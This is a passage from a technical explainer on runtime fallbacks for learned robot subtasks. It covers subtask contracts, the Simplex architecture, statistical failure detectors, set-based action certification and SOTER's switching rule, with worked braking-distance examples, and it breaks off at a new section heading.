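# Runtime fallbacks for learned subtasks that break their contracts

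## Learned subtasks, their contracts and the Simplex architecture

Runtime assurance means keeping a machine within its specification while it operates, by monitoring it and overriding an untrusted component when necessary. Aircraft and control engineers have worked on it for decades. It has become more pressing as robots and vehicles come to rely on machine learning, because engineers can rarely prove that a trained neural network will do its job in every situation it meets. A runtime fallback lets them use the network without that proof. The network normally runs the machine, and when the monitor detects a problem, control passes to a simpler controller that engineers understand better.

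Long jobs complicate runtime fallbacks. A robot that has to cross a building, fetch something and bring it back may use a separate trained controller for each subtask. Each controller starts where the previous one finished, so a problem in one subtask affects the next. Designers have to specify what each subtask must achieve before they decide when to fall back and which fallback to use.

### The subtask contract

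Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, supply the definitions. They work with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy (a rule for choosing the next action from what it has observed so far) by trial, error and reward. A subtask in their framework has an entry set, the states in which the robot may start it; an exit set, the states that count as finishing it; a time horizon of T steps; and the policy that runs in between. The subtask ends when the robot reaches the exit set or when the T steps have gone by, whichever comes first. The contract adds one number, p:

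> From every state in the entry set, the policy reaches the exit set within T steps with probability at least p.

The contract requires a success probability of at least p from every state in the entry set, so a high average is not enough. For example, if a policy always fails from one corner that makes up 1 per cent of the entry set and always succeeds from the rest, test runs from random starting points will show a success rate of about 0.99, but the highest p for which the contract holds is zero.

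Each subtask's exit set must also lie wholly inside the entry set of whichever subtask comes next. Neary and colleagues call a collection of subtasks composable if every exit set lies either wholly inside or wholly outside each entry set, which rules out partial overlap. Suppose the policy for one room may finish anywhere in a doorway, at any speed, but engineers trained the policy for the next room only from slow starts. Some successful finishes then leave the robot in states that the second contract doesn't cover, so the robot could crash even if both policies satisfy their contracts.

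Suppose a robot must cross three rooms in sequence, a simplified version of Neary and colleagues' labyrinth example. It must reach the far side of the third room with probability at least 0.95. Each room has its own learned policy and time limit, and a patch of floor that the robot must never touch (lava, in the original). The doorway between two rooms is the exit set of one subtask and lies inside the entry set of the next. If each policy succeeds with probability at least 0.984 from every entry state, the robot completes the whole crossing with probability at least 0.984³, or about 0.953, which meets the requirement. Contracts of 0.983 per room would guarantee slightly less than 0.95, and contracts of 0.95 per room would guarantee only 0.857.

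The probabilities can be multiplied because each contract holds from every state in which the robot might enter the room. Neary and colleagues prove the general result. For the same reason, engineers can train and test the three policies separately. The three probabilities needn't be equal. If training reaches only 0.97 in the middle room, 0.99 in each of the others compensates. Neary and colleagues use an optimiser to choose the probabilities and revise them as training shows what each policy can achieve.

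The framework needs two changes before it can support fallbacks. First, it treats touching the lava only as a task failure, so the success probability combines this danger with other failures. That is fine for planning, but a fallback has to act before the robot touches the lava, and the success probability doesn't show when that is. The contract should therefore include a separate safety condition that the robot never enters the unsafe states. Second, when a subtask runs out of time, the whole run stops and the task fails. A backup controller is meant to do something more useful at that point.

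### Three kinds of breach

A policy that fails in 16 of 1,000 crossings just meets a contract requiring a 0.984 probability of success, so a single failure is weak evidence that the policy has broken the contract. During operation, it is more useful to check whether the conditions behind the contract still hold and whether the current run is heading for failure. "Breach" here means a problem with either, and there are three kinds.

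The subtask may start outside its entry set, for example because someone has shoved the robot or the previous policy overshot the doorway. The contract then guarantees nothing about what follows, however good the policy is. A subtler cause is the robot mistaking an alcove for the doorway and switching policies too early, so that the next subtask starts in the wrong place. Neary and colleagues assume that some mechanism recognises when the robot has reached an exit state. That assumption is harmless if the robot can observe its state exactly, but much less so if it has only a camera.

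A robot that started properly can also breach the safety condition by approaching a forbidden state, such as by sliding towards the lava. The fallback has to act before the robot enters that state, since no fallback can help afterwards.

A robot can also break its contract by failing to make progress. For example, it may circle in front of a chair, in no danger, while the time limit runs down. This violates the progress condition, which requires the robot to get somewhere. Braking, the obvious response to danger, doesn't help here because a stopped robot makes no progress either.

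### Why tests before deployment leave a gap

Testing alone cannot rule out breaches. To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that a policy succeeds with probability at least 0.984 from one particular starting state, engineers need 186 test runs from that state without a failure. A doorway contains infinitely many starting states, because position, heading and speed can all vary. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know the exact success probability from the worst entry state, so they estimate it from trial runs. Engineers can sample more densely and argue that neighbouring states behave alike, but that argument rests on an assumption about the network that the tests don't establish.

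Even a perfect estimate describes the rooms only as they were on the day of the test. It may no longer hold after somebody polishes the floor or moves the lamp that helped the camera find the door. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) lists distribution shift (conditions drifting away from those in the training data), open environments, uncertain perception and incomplete models among the reasons a gap remains after all the work at design time.

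Incomplete models undermine proofs as well as tests. Simulator tests and proofs about equations of motion tell engineers about the simulator or the equations, which may differ from the real system. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) warn in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that safety guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system departs significantly from it. This applies even to a backup controller with a safety proof. Its only advantage over the learned policy is that it is simple enough for engineers to state the proof's assumptions and leave room for error in them.

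### The Simplex architecture

The usual fallback arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which combines the learned policy (or any other unverified controller), a backup controller, and a switching module that decides which of the two acts. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes a loop in which a model of the machine and its surroundings, built from sensor data, feeds both controllers. Each computes a command, and the switching module sends one of them to the motors. Crenshaw reduces the choice to an if-then rule: if the system is safe with high confidence, use the complex controller's command, and otherwise use the simple backup's. In the classic demonstration, a cart that balances an upright rod, "high confidence" means that the rod's angle and the cart's position are within tighter limits than those within which the rod stays up. The module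 must switch while the backup can still keep the system safe, and that point takes some care to determine.

What the arrangement buys is a shift in the burden of proof. Engineers have to verify the backup controller and the switching module. They don't have to verify the learned policy, and as Hobbs and colleagues point out, they don't have to repeat the verification when somebody changes it. A team could retrain the policy for the second room every night and leave the safety argument alone. (Hobbs and colleagues add that runtime assurance is no substitute for having some confidence in the main controller to begin with.)

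The untrusted controller can even be a person. Hobbs and colleagues open with an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. These jets had carried an automatic ground-collision system for less than two years, and it required no proof about the pilot's behavior. The system detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

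Simplex began as a way to upgrade the software of feedback control and radar systems safely while they were running. Factories had the same problem. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995), a report from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, describes a plant whose research department had found a way to improve yield and quality. It required only a small change to the code, but the technician who wrote the code had left, the last attempt to modify it had brought down the whole process, and the line manager did not want to make the change.

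The standard protection of the time, several identical computers voting on each output, did not help. An upgrade to a minority of the computers had no effect because the majority outvoted them, and a bug in an upgrade to the majority made the system fail. Sha and colleagues solved this by no longer requiring redundant controllers to agree. Two controllers may give quite different commands so long as both meet the same safety specifications, which exclude states that cause damage or injury, and performance specifications, such as response time. A new controller may run as long as it meets these requirements, and a trusted safety controller takes over when it doesn't. At demonstrations, they invited the audience to put arbitrary bugs into the program that balanced the rod, and they report that the new software could improve the balancing but could not make it worse.

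The idea's slogan comes from Lui Sha's article *Using simplicity to control complexity* (*IEEE Software*, 2001). Sha questioned the common belief that diversity in software makes it robust, and proposed relying on something simple enough to trust. He often cites the Boeing 777 as a real example. According to his *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), it has a sophisticated controller written for that aircraft and a secondary one based on control laws that had been used on the Boeing 747 for more than 25 years. While the sophisticated controller flies, the aircraft should stay within the envelope in which the secondary one can keep it stable.

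In the same paper, Sha attaches conditions that are easy to forget when the untrusted part is a neural network rather than a few hundred lines of control code. Faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the backup or the switching logic, and the backup must get its computing time on schedule. If a large network takes up processor time that the backup needs, the proof about the backup no longer applies.

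### Staying safe and finishing the job

Sha's 2008 paper gives two examples that differ in a way that matters for subtasks. In one, engineers have a fast sorting program that they can't verify and a slow one, bubble sort, that they can. A trusted wrapper lets the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or alter any, and then checks whether the result is in order. If the fast program misses its deadline or gets the order wrong, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, and the worst that can happen is a delay.

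The other example is control of a physical system, where the guarantee is weaker. Sha writes that it may be impossible to tell whether a complex controller's command is correct, but the switching module can check whether the state after the command will still lie within the stability margin. The module rejects a command that might take the state outside the margin, and any other command gets "the benefit of doubt". This keeps the system stable but doesn't guarantee that it reaches its goal. The two examples also differ physically, because a robot's backup has to carry on from wherever the learned policy left the robot, whereas bubble sort has the same items to work on whatever the fast program did to their order.

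The smaller guarantee is enough for balancing a rod, because the task is only to keep the rod upright. Hobbs and colleagues define safety in a similar way, as staying within a set of states for all time. A robot parked well clear of the lava in the second room also meets that definition, but when the time limit passes it has failed its subtask and therefore the crossing. If the backup controller can only brake and wait, every handover that lasts until the time limit counts against the 16 failures in 1,000 that the room's contract allows, even when the learned policy would have succeeded.

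Current thinking about Simplex still leans towards safety. In a research agenda published in 2026, Zheng and colleagues make it the runtime layer for machines that incorporate foundation models, the large general-purpose networks used in language and vision systems. The learned part may include perception, reasoning and planning as well as control, and it controls the machine only while the monitored conditions hold. For the backup, they suggest emergency braking, collision avoidance, hovering, aborting or restricted speed. They require it to maintain or recover safety, but not to match the learned controller's functionality. The agenda is evidence of where the field expects to use Simplex, not of how well Simplex works with models that large. The backup's role is close to the one Sha gave it for the balanced rod. A robot that has to get through the next door on time needs a backup that can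 do more than keep it safe, or some way of giving control back to the learned part.

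## Detecting that a subtask has broken its contract

A monitor can use an estimate of the robot's position and speed, the clock, camera images, the actions that the learned policy proposes, and sometimes the activations inside the policy's network. If the position and speed estimate is reliable, the monitor can establish facts, such as whether the robot is inside the entry set. Images and activations usually yield only a score. A high score means that the run looks unlike successful runs, which is evidence of a breach but may be misleading.

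### Checking the entry set

The easiest check to run comes before the policy starts. Suppose the first policy may leave the doorway at any speed, but the second room's contract covers only speeds of up to 0.5 metres per second. The entry check then tests whether the robot is between the door posts and moving at no more than 0.5 metres per second. If the robot comes through at 0.6, the second policy might still cope, but nobody has tested it at that speed, so the figure of 0.984 no longer applies. If one in twenty successful first crossings ends above the speed limit and the second policy starts anyway, the guarantee for all three rooms drops from 0.953 to about 0.905.

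With an entry check, the switching module can delay the second policy until the backup controller has brought the speed below 0.5. Correcting a speed that is slightly too high takes a moment, but correcting a heading that is slightly off may require backing out of the doorway.

The check needs a margin for measurement error. If the speed reading can be off by at most 0.05, the module should accept readings only up to 0.45. As long as that error bound is correct, the module never accepts a start that is too fast, but it rejects some valid ones. An exact check like this requires a state the robot can measure and an explicit entry set, and robots that work from camera images often have neither.

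Some systems don't check whether the next skill can start from the current state, and rely on training instead. Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, define each skill by a start set, a policy and a success set, but during a run their monitor tests only whether the current skill has reached its success set before control passes to the next skill. To make a robot arm's skills fit together, they run each trained skill 500 times in simulation, save the complete state at every success, and train the next skill from those states. *BOSS* (2025), a benchmark for long robot tasks, mentions other methods: training a separate policy to bridge the gap between skills, widening the next skill's start set, and pushing the earlier skill's end states towards that set. All of these methods make a mismatch less likely, but none detects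 one when it happens.

Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, measured how bad the mismatch can be in simulated household chores. They used vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Starting from clean saved states, the skills succeeded in 28 of 29 attempts at picking things up, 27 of 35 at moving to a target and 7 of 7 at opening doors. When each skill had to start wherever the previous one had stopped, the same networks completed on average only 19.5 per cent of the steps in the reference plans. A mismatch can arise when navigation ends because the object is visible across the room, and the grasping skill starts from a place where the arm can't reach it. At most hand-offs, though, the skill in progress had started from an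 awkward position and used up its steps without getting the robot ready for the next skill, rather than ending too early.

Rui and colleagues then changed only the test for finishing navigation, from having reached the area to having the target within arm's reach. Recorded failures to get into position rose from 23 to 35 because the stricter test caught hand-offs that the looser one had missed. The robot went back and tried again more often, and it solved one chore in ten instead of none. With one run per chore, that improvement is very weak evidence. The most common problem was still that the robot reached the object, handle or shelf and then failed to grasp, operate or place something properly, which an entry check can't fix.

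Their check was also inexact. Every 200 simulation steps, they used a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to assess from three camera views whether the skill had finished. The robot started the next skill after the first sufficiently confident yes. Human reviewers agreed with 20 of the 21 failure verdicts they could settle. Rui and colleagues don't report how often a yes was wrong, the error that starts a skill outside its entry set.

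### False alarms and missed breaches

A false alarm is an alarm during a run that the learned policy would have completed properly. A missed breach is a run that goes wrong without an alarm. Researchers usually score each run as a whole. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), a detector is correct on a failed run if it raises an alarm at any point, and correct on a successful run only if it never raises one. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detector's accuracy on failed runs and its accuracy on successful runs, so tossing a coin for each run would score 0.5 on average.

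Lowering the alarm threshold catches more breaches but raises more false alarms, and the tradeoff is often worse than the percentages suggest. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) tested a detector on 2,772 runs of π0.5, a general-purpose robot policy, of which 135 failed. The detector flagged 80 per cent of the failures and 2.0 per cent of the successes at a strict threshold, and 96 per cent and 6.1 per cent at a looser one. The looser threshold therefore catches about 22 more failures but interrupts about 108 more successful runs.

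The better the policy, the larger the share of alarms that are false. A policy that just meets the 0.984 contract fails 16 times in 1,000 runs. A detector that catches all 16 failures, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, also raises about 49 false alarms, so about three alarms in four are false. This is acceptable if the backup controller can finish crossing the room. If it can only brake, the monitor will cause more failures than it prevents.

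### A statistical detector and its calibration

Agia and colleagues built their detector, Sentinel, for policies that plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again, so that consecutive plans overlap. The overlapping parts tend to agree when a run goes well, but not when the policy keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. Because a good policy may still have several sensible options, Sentinel samples a batch of plans each time and compares its distribution with that of the previous batch, instead of comparing two single plans. It adds up the disagreement over the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

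A policy can also fail consistently, for example by putting an object in the wrong place. On tests dominated by such failures, the consistency measure caught only 44 per cent. Agia and colleagues therefore added a vision-language model that is given the video, the task and its time limit, and together the two caught 93 per cent. The model took 14 seconds on average to answer, which they considered acceptable because a stalled robot is seldom an emergency. A deadline, or a critic that estimates the chance of finishing, can test for stalling with less computation. On a real robot pushing a chair, the combined detector caught all 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successes. Ten failures are weak evidence, because a detector that misses a quarter of all failures would still catch all ten about once in eighteen attempts.

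The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a way of turning past scores into an error bound. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses the simplest version, which sets the threshold at the highest score reached in any of 19 successful runs. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its peak score is equally likely to take any rank among the 20 peaks, so it exceeds the threshold with probability at most 1 in 20. The bound covers the whole run, however often the monitor checks the score. Agia and colleagues calibrated their real robot with ten successful runs, so by the same argument they can't support a bound below 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent.

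This bounds only the false alarm rate. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains, for the same consistency measure, that calibration on successes can't guarantee that the detector catches failures, and can't limit false alarms when the policy succeeds in unfamiliar conditions. The bound also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set of 19 runs can give a worse rate. It also assumes that new runs come from the same conditions as the calibration runs, which is no longer true if somebody polishes the floor.

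Bounding the rate of missed breaches requires examples of failure. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) starts from recorded error states and raises an alert whenever the robot comes close enough to one of them. The ranking argument then limits the miss rate, which is the share of unsafe runs that get no warning. If a tenth of runs became unsafe before the alert was added, and the designer wants at most one in a hundred to do so without warning, the miss rate must be at most 0.1. Lowering it further can mean more alerts during safe runs. Engineers also may not want to collect many failures from a robot near people or lava.

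### What later detectors achieve

Researchers next let the threshold vary over the run, since scores rise and fall even when all goes well. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) did this while keeping the bound on false alarms. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, combined two scores, one for how unfamiliar the camera images are and one for how scattered the proposed actions are. They compared an alarm that needs both scores to be high with one that needs either, over five tasks that included unfamiliar conditions:

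| Alarm needs | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | Varies over the run | 91% | 35% |
| Both scores | Constant | 59% | 13% |
| Either score | Varies over the run | 100% | 95% |
| Either score | Constant | 93% | 57% |

Their proof limits false alarms for the two-score alarm with a constant threshold, which misses two failures in five. It doesn't apply to the varying threshold that produced the 91 per cent. (They also tried a varying threshold that the proof does cover. With both scores required, it caught 72 per cent and interrupted 16 per cent.)

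*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) provides the most thorough recent comparison. Its monitor has two parts. A detector estimates the risk of failure from the current camera images. A predictor uses the same images and the policy's proposed actions to forecast the detector's internal summary of the scene after those actions, then passes the forecast through the detector's last stage to get a future risk. The monitor raises an alarm if either risk crosses its threshold. The team set both thresholds using successful runs held out from training.

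Training the predictor requires both failed and successful runs, but nobody has to mark where a failure began. Every image from a successful run gets a target risk of 0, and the targets in a failed run rise steadily from 0 to 1. To check whether the predictor uses the proposed actions, Liu and colleagues replaced them with actions from other runs of the same task, and the predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 0.764 to 0.665.

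On two real robot arms, with 40 test runs per task, the complete monitor reached a balanced accuracy of 0.713 at folding cloth, 0.900 at stacking plates and 0.800 at picking up cubes. It had the best or joint best accuracy on each task. A balanced accuracy of 0.8 means that the miss rate and the false-alarm rate add up to 0.4, such as 20 per cent each. The detector takes about 10 milliseconds per check and the predictor adds about 14 to the policy's own 67, so the monitor is fast enough to use. It has trouble with new tasks. In simulation, balanced accuracy on tasks absent from training was 0.677, even after the team had recalibrated the thresholds on those tasks. The real-robot experiment only logged the alarms, so it doesn't show what would have happened if a backup had taken over.

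Liu and colleagues ran the older detectors on the same recordings. The consistency measure from 2024, which had exceeded 0.9 on one of its original simulated tasks, scored between 0.506 and 0.578 on three newer policies in simulation and between 0.546 and 0.721 on the real arms. A detector's published accuracy seems to apply only to the policy and tasks on which it was measured.

Some of the published accuracy of failure detectors may come from run length. Failed runs often continue until time runs out, while successful ones stop early, so a detector can score well just by recognising that a run has gone on too long. *EgoOddball* (2026) cites an evaluation in which a counter of action sequences separated failures from successes perfectly, scoring 1.000 where chance is 0.5. In the same evaluation, controlling for early exposure cut a progress monitor's score from 0.979 to 0.637.

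In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) went through 500 simulated runs for each of three policies, frame by frame, and marked when each failure began. The common failures were repeated useless grasps, freezing, and large movements that achieved nothing, all of which breach the progress condition. Their better detector for the policy π0 scored 0.905 on the same scale at distinguishing failing moments from normal ones on new tasks. Their best score for the policy OpenVLA was 0.665.

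An alarm must also come early enough for the backup to act. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) describes a monitor that predicted every fall of a walking robot. Under the hardest pushes, its confident warnings came on average 0.58 seconds before the torso hit the ground, which might be enough time to soften a fall. Robot arms usually have more time, but *Body and Soul* (2026) cites work in which researchers predicted failures early but found that none of four interventions reliably improved success.

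### Why testing each action fails under retries

A switching module can also test each proposed action before the robot carries it out. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie et al., 2026) shows that requesting another action from the policy after one fails can badly damage the test.

Suppose that every proposed action is unsafe, and that the test wrongly admits an unsafe action with probability 0.05. If the tests err independently, the probability that at least one of k proposals passes is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 0.40 after 10 proposals and 0.92 after 50. The robot carries out the first action that passes, so these are also the probabilities that it does something unsafe. This can happen even if the policy isn't adversarial, as long as it keeps proposing actions.

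Independence matters here because if every verdict relies on the same bad position estimate, the tests all err together and retries add nothing. With no assumption about how the errors are related, the worst-case probability of at least one error in k tries is k times 0.05, which reaches 1 at 20 tries.

The same arithmetic applies to entry checks. In the household experiments, the navigation skill could run for up to 800 steps, with a check every 200, and the robot moved on after the first confident yes. If each check independently had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly passing an unready robot, the probability that at least one of four checks would pass it would be 0.19.

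Wan and colleagues solve this problem by having the module certify a whole set of allowed actions before it considers any proposal. Engineers must then control the probability that the set contains even one unsafe action. If that probability is at most 0.05, the risk of carrying out an unsafe action is also at most 0.05, whether the module considers 50 proposals or 5,000, because the robot carries out only actions from the set and retrying doesn't change the set. Wan and colleagues also prove that no weaker condition can guarantee this bound for every possible policy. A policy that happened to know the true state could pick the unsafe action whenever the set contained one, so the worst-case risk equals the probability that the set contains an unsafe action.

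One way to build the set is to take a region that very probably contains the robot's true state and allow only actions that are safe from everywhere in it. If the robot's estimated distance from the lava is 0.5 metres and the estimate may be off by 0.2, the module allows only actions that would be safe at 0.3 metres. The region has to cover all the measured quantities jointly, because thirteen 95 per cent intervals, if independent, contain the whole true state only 51 per cent of the time.

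### The bound over a whole run

In this framework an action is viable if it respects the safety condition and leaves the backup controller able to take over. Let ᾱₜ be an upper bound on the probability that the set at step t contains an action that isn't viable. For a run of T steps, Wan and colleagues prove:

> P(the robot breaks the safety condition within T steps) ≤ ᾱ₁ + ᾱ₂ + … + ᾱ_T + η

The last term, η, is the risk left over from design, the probability that the safety argument for the backup and the viable actions fails. At 0.05 per step, the risks add up to 1 after 20 steps and the bound is worthless. Even 0.001 per step adds up to 0.1 over 100 steps. Engineers can get a tighter bound by using a region that contains the true state throughout the run with probability at least 1 − Γ. If the module computes the allowed actions deterministically from that region, the bound shrinks to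 Γ + η. With Γ at 0.01 and η at 0.002, for example, the risk for the whole run is at most 0.012.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Every command from the learned policy passes through the module, and anything outside the allowed set triggers the backup.
- The policy can't talk its way past the check. It may suggest actions that narrow the set, but a rule that waives certification when the policy reports high confidence destroys the guarantee.
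- The backup works from every state that earlier correct checks can lead to, except with probability η.
- All the probability bounds hold whatever policy is proposing actions and whatever has happened so far in the run.

(There is also a technical condition on the sets, which always holds when the number of actions is finite.)

Conformal thresholds like those above don't meet the last item on that list on their own. They come from the runs of one particular policy, and Wan and colleagues point out that such calibration doesn't by itself give a bound for every policy. A team that retrains its policy can keep a set-based safety argument, but it would have to recalibrate a statistical detector each time. The theorem also doesn't cover the progress condition. A module that rejects everything and leaves the robot with its backup satisfies the bound, but may never get the robot across the room.

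### When two states look alike

The bound is useful only if the module can tell safe situations from unsafe ones. Suppose the lamp in the second room has failed, and the camera shows a dark patch ahead that could be shadow or lava. Driving forward is fine in one case and forbidden in the other. Wan and colleagues prove a limit that applies to any method of deciding. It relates three quantities:

- ᾱ, the error: an upper bound on the probability that the module allows some unsafe action when the patch is lava.
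- β, the lost usefulness: the most often that the module may withhold permission to drive forward when the patch is shadow.
- δ, the distinguishability: the total variation distance between what the module observes in the two cases. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two cases give to any one event, such as the image being darker than some level. It is 0 if the observations are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap.

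The theorem is that ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1. The proof starts with a shadow patch, for which the module permits driving forward with probability at least 1 − β. Switching from shadow to lava changes the probability of any decision by at most δ, so the module still permits driving forward, now in error, with probability at least 1 − β − δ.

If δ = 0.1 and the required usefulness is 0.95, then β = 0.05 and the error is at least 1 − 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.85. A module that lets the robot cross nearly every shadow will therefore also let it drive into the lava at least 85 times in 100. If the designer instead requires an error of at most 0.05, the module can let the robot cross a shadow at most 15 per cent of the time. Achieving both a usefulness of 0.95 and an error of 0.05 requires a δ of at least 0.9, and a cleverer detector can't raise δ using the same observations.

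Observing more, for instance by tilting the camera or moving closer, can help, but only if shadow and lava look different from some viewpoint. Otherwise, Wan and colleagues leave three ways to stay safe without telling them apart. Engineers can show beforehand that the robot never meets lava in that part of the room, which removes the dangerous case. The module can allow only actions that are safe in both cases, such as going round the patch. If no such action exists, the module must hand control to the backup, which must also be safe in both cases.

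## Switching before a safety limit is crossed, and returning control afterwards

A switching module can detect danger correctly and still switch too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. The module has to switch while the car is still in the recoverable set, the states from which the backup controller can avoid the wall. How early it must switch depends on the car's speed, its brakes and how often the module checks.

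After a takeover, the module must also determine when to return control to the learned policy. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) point out in *SOTER* that most earlier work on runtime assurance dealt only with the switch to the backup. SOTER, a programming framework for robots, has a rule for switching in both directions.

### SOTER's switching rule

The rule uses two sets of states. The larger is the recoverable set, which Desai and colleagues write as φ_safe. Inside it lies a smaller set, φ_safer, from which the learned policy may take over again. "Return set" is a convenient name for it. The switching module runs once every Δ seconds, reads the current state and applies this rule:

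- If the backup is in control and the state is in the return set, give control to the learned policy.
- If the learned policy is in control and some sequence of commands could take the system out of the recoverable set within 2Δ seconds, give control to the backup.
- Otherwise, change nothing.

The test for switching to the backup considers every command the machine can carry out, regardless of which one the learned policy chooses. Engineers therefore need to know only the range of commands the policy can issue, such as the hardest acceleration it can request. This makes the test cautious, because the module applies it in the same way to a careful policy as to a reckless one.

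Desai and colleagues call a module well-formed if it meets these conditions:

- The switching module runs every Δ seconds, and the learned policy and the backup each run at least that often. Both send the same types of command, so that one can replace the other.
- Starting anywhere in the recoverable set, the backup keeps the system in that set for ever.
- Starting anywhere in the recoverable set, the backup eventually brings the system into the return set and holds it there for at least Δ seconds. That is long enough for the switching module to run once.
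- Starting anywhere in the return set, no sequence of commands can take the system out of the recoverable set within 2Δ seconds.

Proving that a particular backup meets its conditions is separate work, for which Desai and colleagues relied on existing tools.

### A vehicle approaching a wall

In a one-dimensional example, a vehicle drives towards a wall at speed v and can accelerate or brake at a rate a. Braking to a standstill takes v²/(2a) metres, which is 2 metres at 4 m/s with a = 4 m/s². The backup brakes as hard as it can, so the recoverable set contains every state in which the distance to the wall is at least v²/(2a).

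The switching module has to allow for the worst commands over the next t = 2Δ seconds, and the worst thing the learned policy can do is accelerate towards the wall. In that time the vehicle covers vt + at²/2 metres and reaches a speed of v + at. It then needs another (v + at)²/(2a) metres to stop. Adding the two distances gives the point at which the module must switch:

> switching distance = v²/(2a) + 2vt + at²

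With Δ = 0.1 seconds, t is 0.2 seconds and the distance is 2 + 1.6 + 0.16 = 3.76 metres. With Δ = 0.5 seconds, t is 1 second and the distance is 2 + 8 + 4 = 14 metres. The increase comes entirely from slower checking, since the vehicle and its brakes are the same in both cases.

| Time between checks, Δ | Switching distance at 4 m/s | Switching distance at a standstill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 2.16 m | 0.002 m |
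| 0.05 s | 2.84 m | 0.04 m |
| 0.1 s | 3.76 m | 0.16 m |
| 0.2 s | 5.84 m | 0.64 m |
| 0.5 s | 14 m | 4 m |

The margin beyond the 2 metres of braking grows faster than Δ. Checking every 0.5 seconds instead of every 0.1 raises it from 1.76 to 12 metres, an almost sevenfold increase for a fivefold increase in Δ. With Δ = 0.5, the learned policy can't have control of even a parked vehicle within 4 metres of the wall, because it might accelerate for a second before the backup can act. In a room with a patch of lava in the middle, a robot that checked this infrequently would spend most of its time under backup control.

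A hard limit on the commands greatly reduces the switching distances. If the motor physically can't exceed 4 m/s, the vehicle covers at most 4t metres before it starts to brake, and the distances fall to 2.8 metres for Δ = 0.1 and 6 metres for Δ = 0.5.

*SOTER on ROS* (Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues, 2020) shows the same caution in a simulated drone exploring a small walled area. Here, Δ is the number of waypoints the module looks ahead in the flight plan. Raising Δ from 1 to 2 kept the drone farther from the walls.

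### Why one period of look-ahead is too short

The module checks again after Δ seconds, so looking ahead by Δ might seem enough. In the wall example with Δ = 0.1 seconds, this module would switch at 2.84 metres from the wall. Suppose a check finds the vehicle at 2.85 metres, so the learned policy keeps control and accelerates. At the next check, the vehicle is 2.43 metres from the wall and moving at 4.4 m/s. It needs 2.42 metres to stop, so the module switches with one centimetre to spare.

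The backup, however, runs on its own schedule, and its next turn may be up to 0.1 seconds away. Until then, the motors keep carrying out the last command, which was to accelerate. When the backup brakes, the vehicle is 1.97 metres from the wall, moving at 4.8 m/s, and needs 2.88 metres to stop. It hits the wall at about 2.7 m/s.

With a look-ahead of 2Δ, the vehicle passes the check only if it is at least 3.76 metres away. From 3.77 metres, the same sequence of events brings it to 3.35 metres at the next check, where the module switches. If the backup then takes the full 0.1 seconds to act, it starts braking at 2.89 metres and needs 2.88 metres. The two periods in the look-ahead cover the wait for the next check and then the wait for the backup to act.

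Desai and colleagues prove the general result by induction, which means showing that a statement is true at the start and that each step keeps it true. Their statement is that one of two things always holds. Either the backup is in control and the system is in the recoverable set, or the learned policy is in control and no commands could take the system out of the recoverable set within Δ seconds. Every SOTER module starts with the backup in control, so the statement is true at the start as long as the system begins in the recoverable set. At each check, there are four possibilities:

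- The backup keeps control. By the conditions above, it also keeps the system in the recoverable set.
- The learned policy gets control back. The state is then in the return set, so the system is safe for 2Δ seconds whatever the policy does. When the next check comes, at least Δ of those seconds remain.
- The learned policy keeps control. The module has just confirmed that the system is safe for 2Δ seconds, so again at least Δ seconds remain at the next check.
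- The learned policy loses control. At least Δ seconds of safety remain from the previous check, and the backup runs within that time. It therefore takes over inside the recoverable set and stays there.

The safety proof does not use the condition that the backup must reach the return set, so a module that never returned control would be just as safe.

The conclusion is certain rather than probable, but only if its premises hold. Desai and colleagues assume that the position estimate is accurate within known bounds, but a robot with only a camera may not have such an estimate. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026) also lists model accuracy and sampling rate among the factors that affect safety in practice. In the wall example, if worn brakes could decelerate at only 3 m/s², stopping from 4 m/s would take 2.67 metres instead of 2, and the module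 would be using the wrong recoverable set.

### Returning control without oscillation

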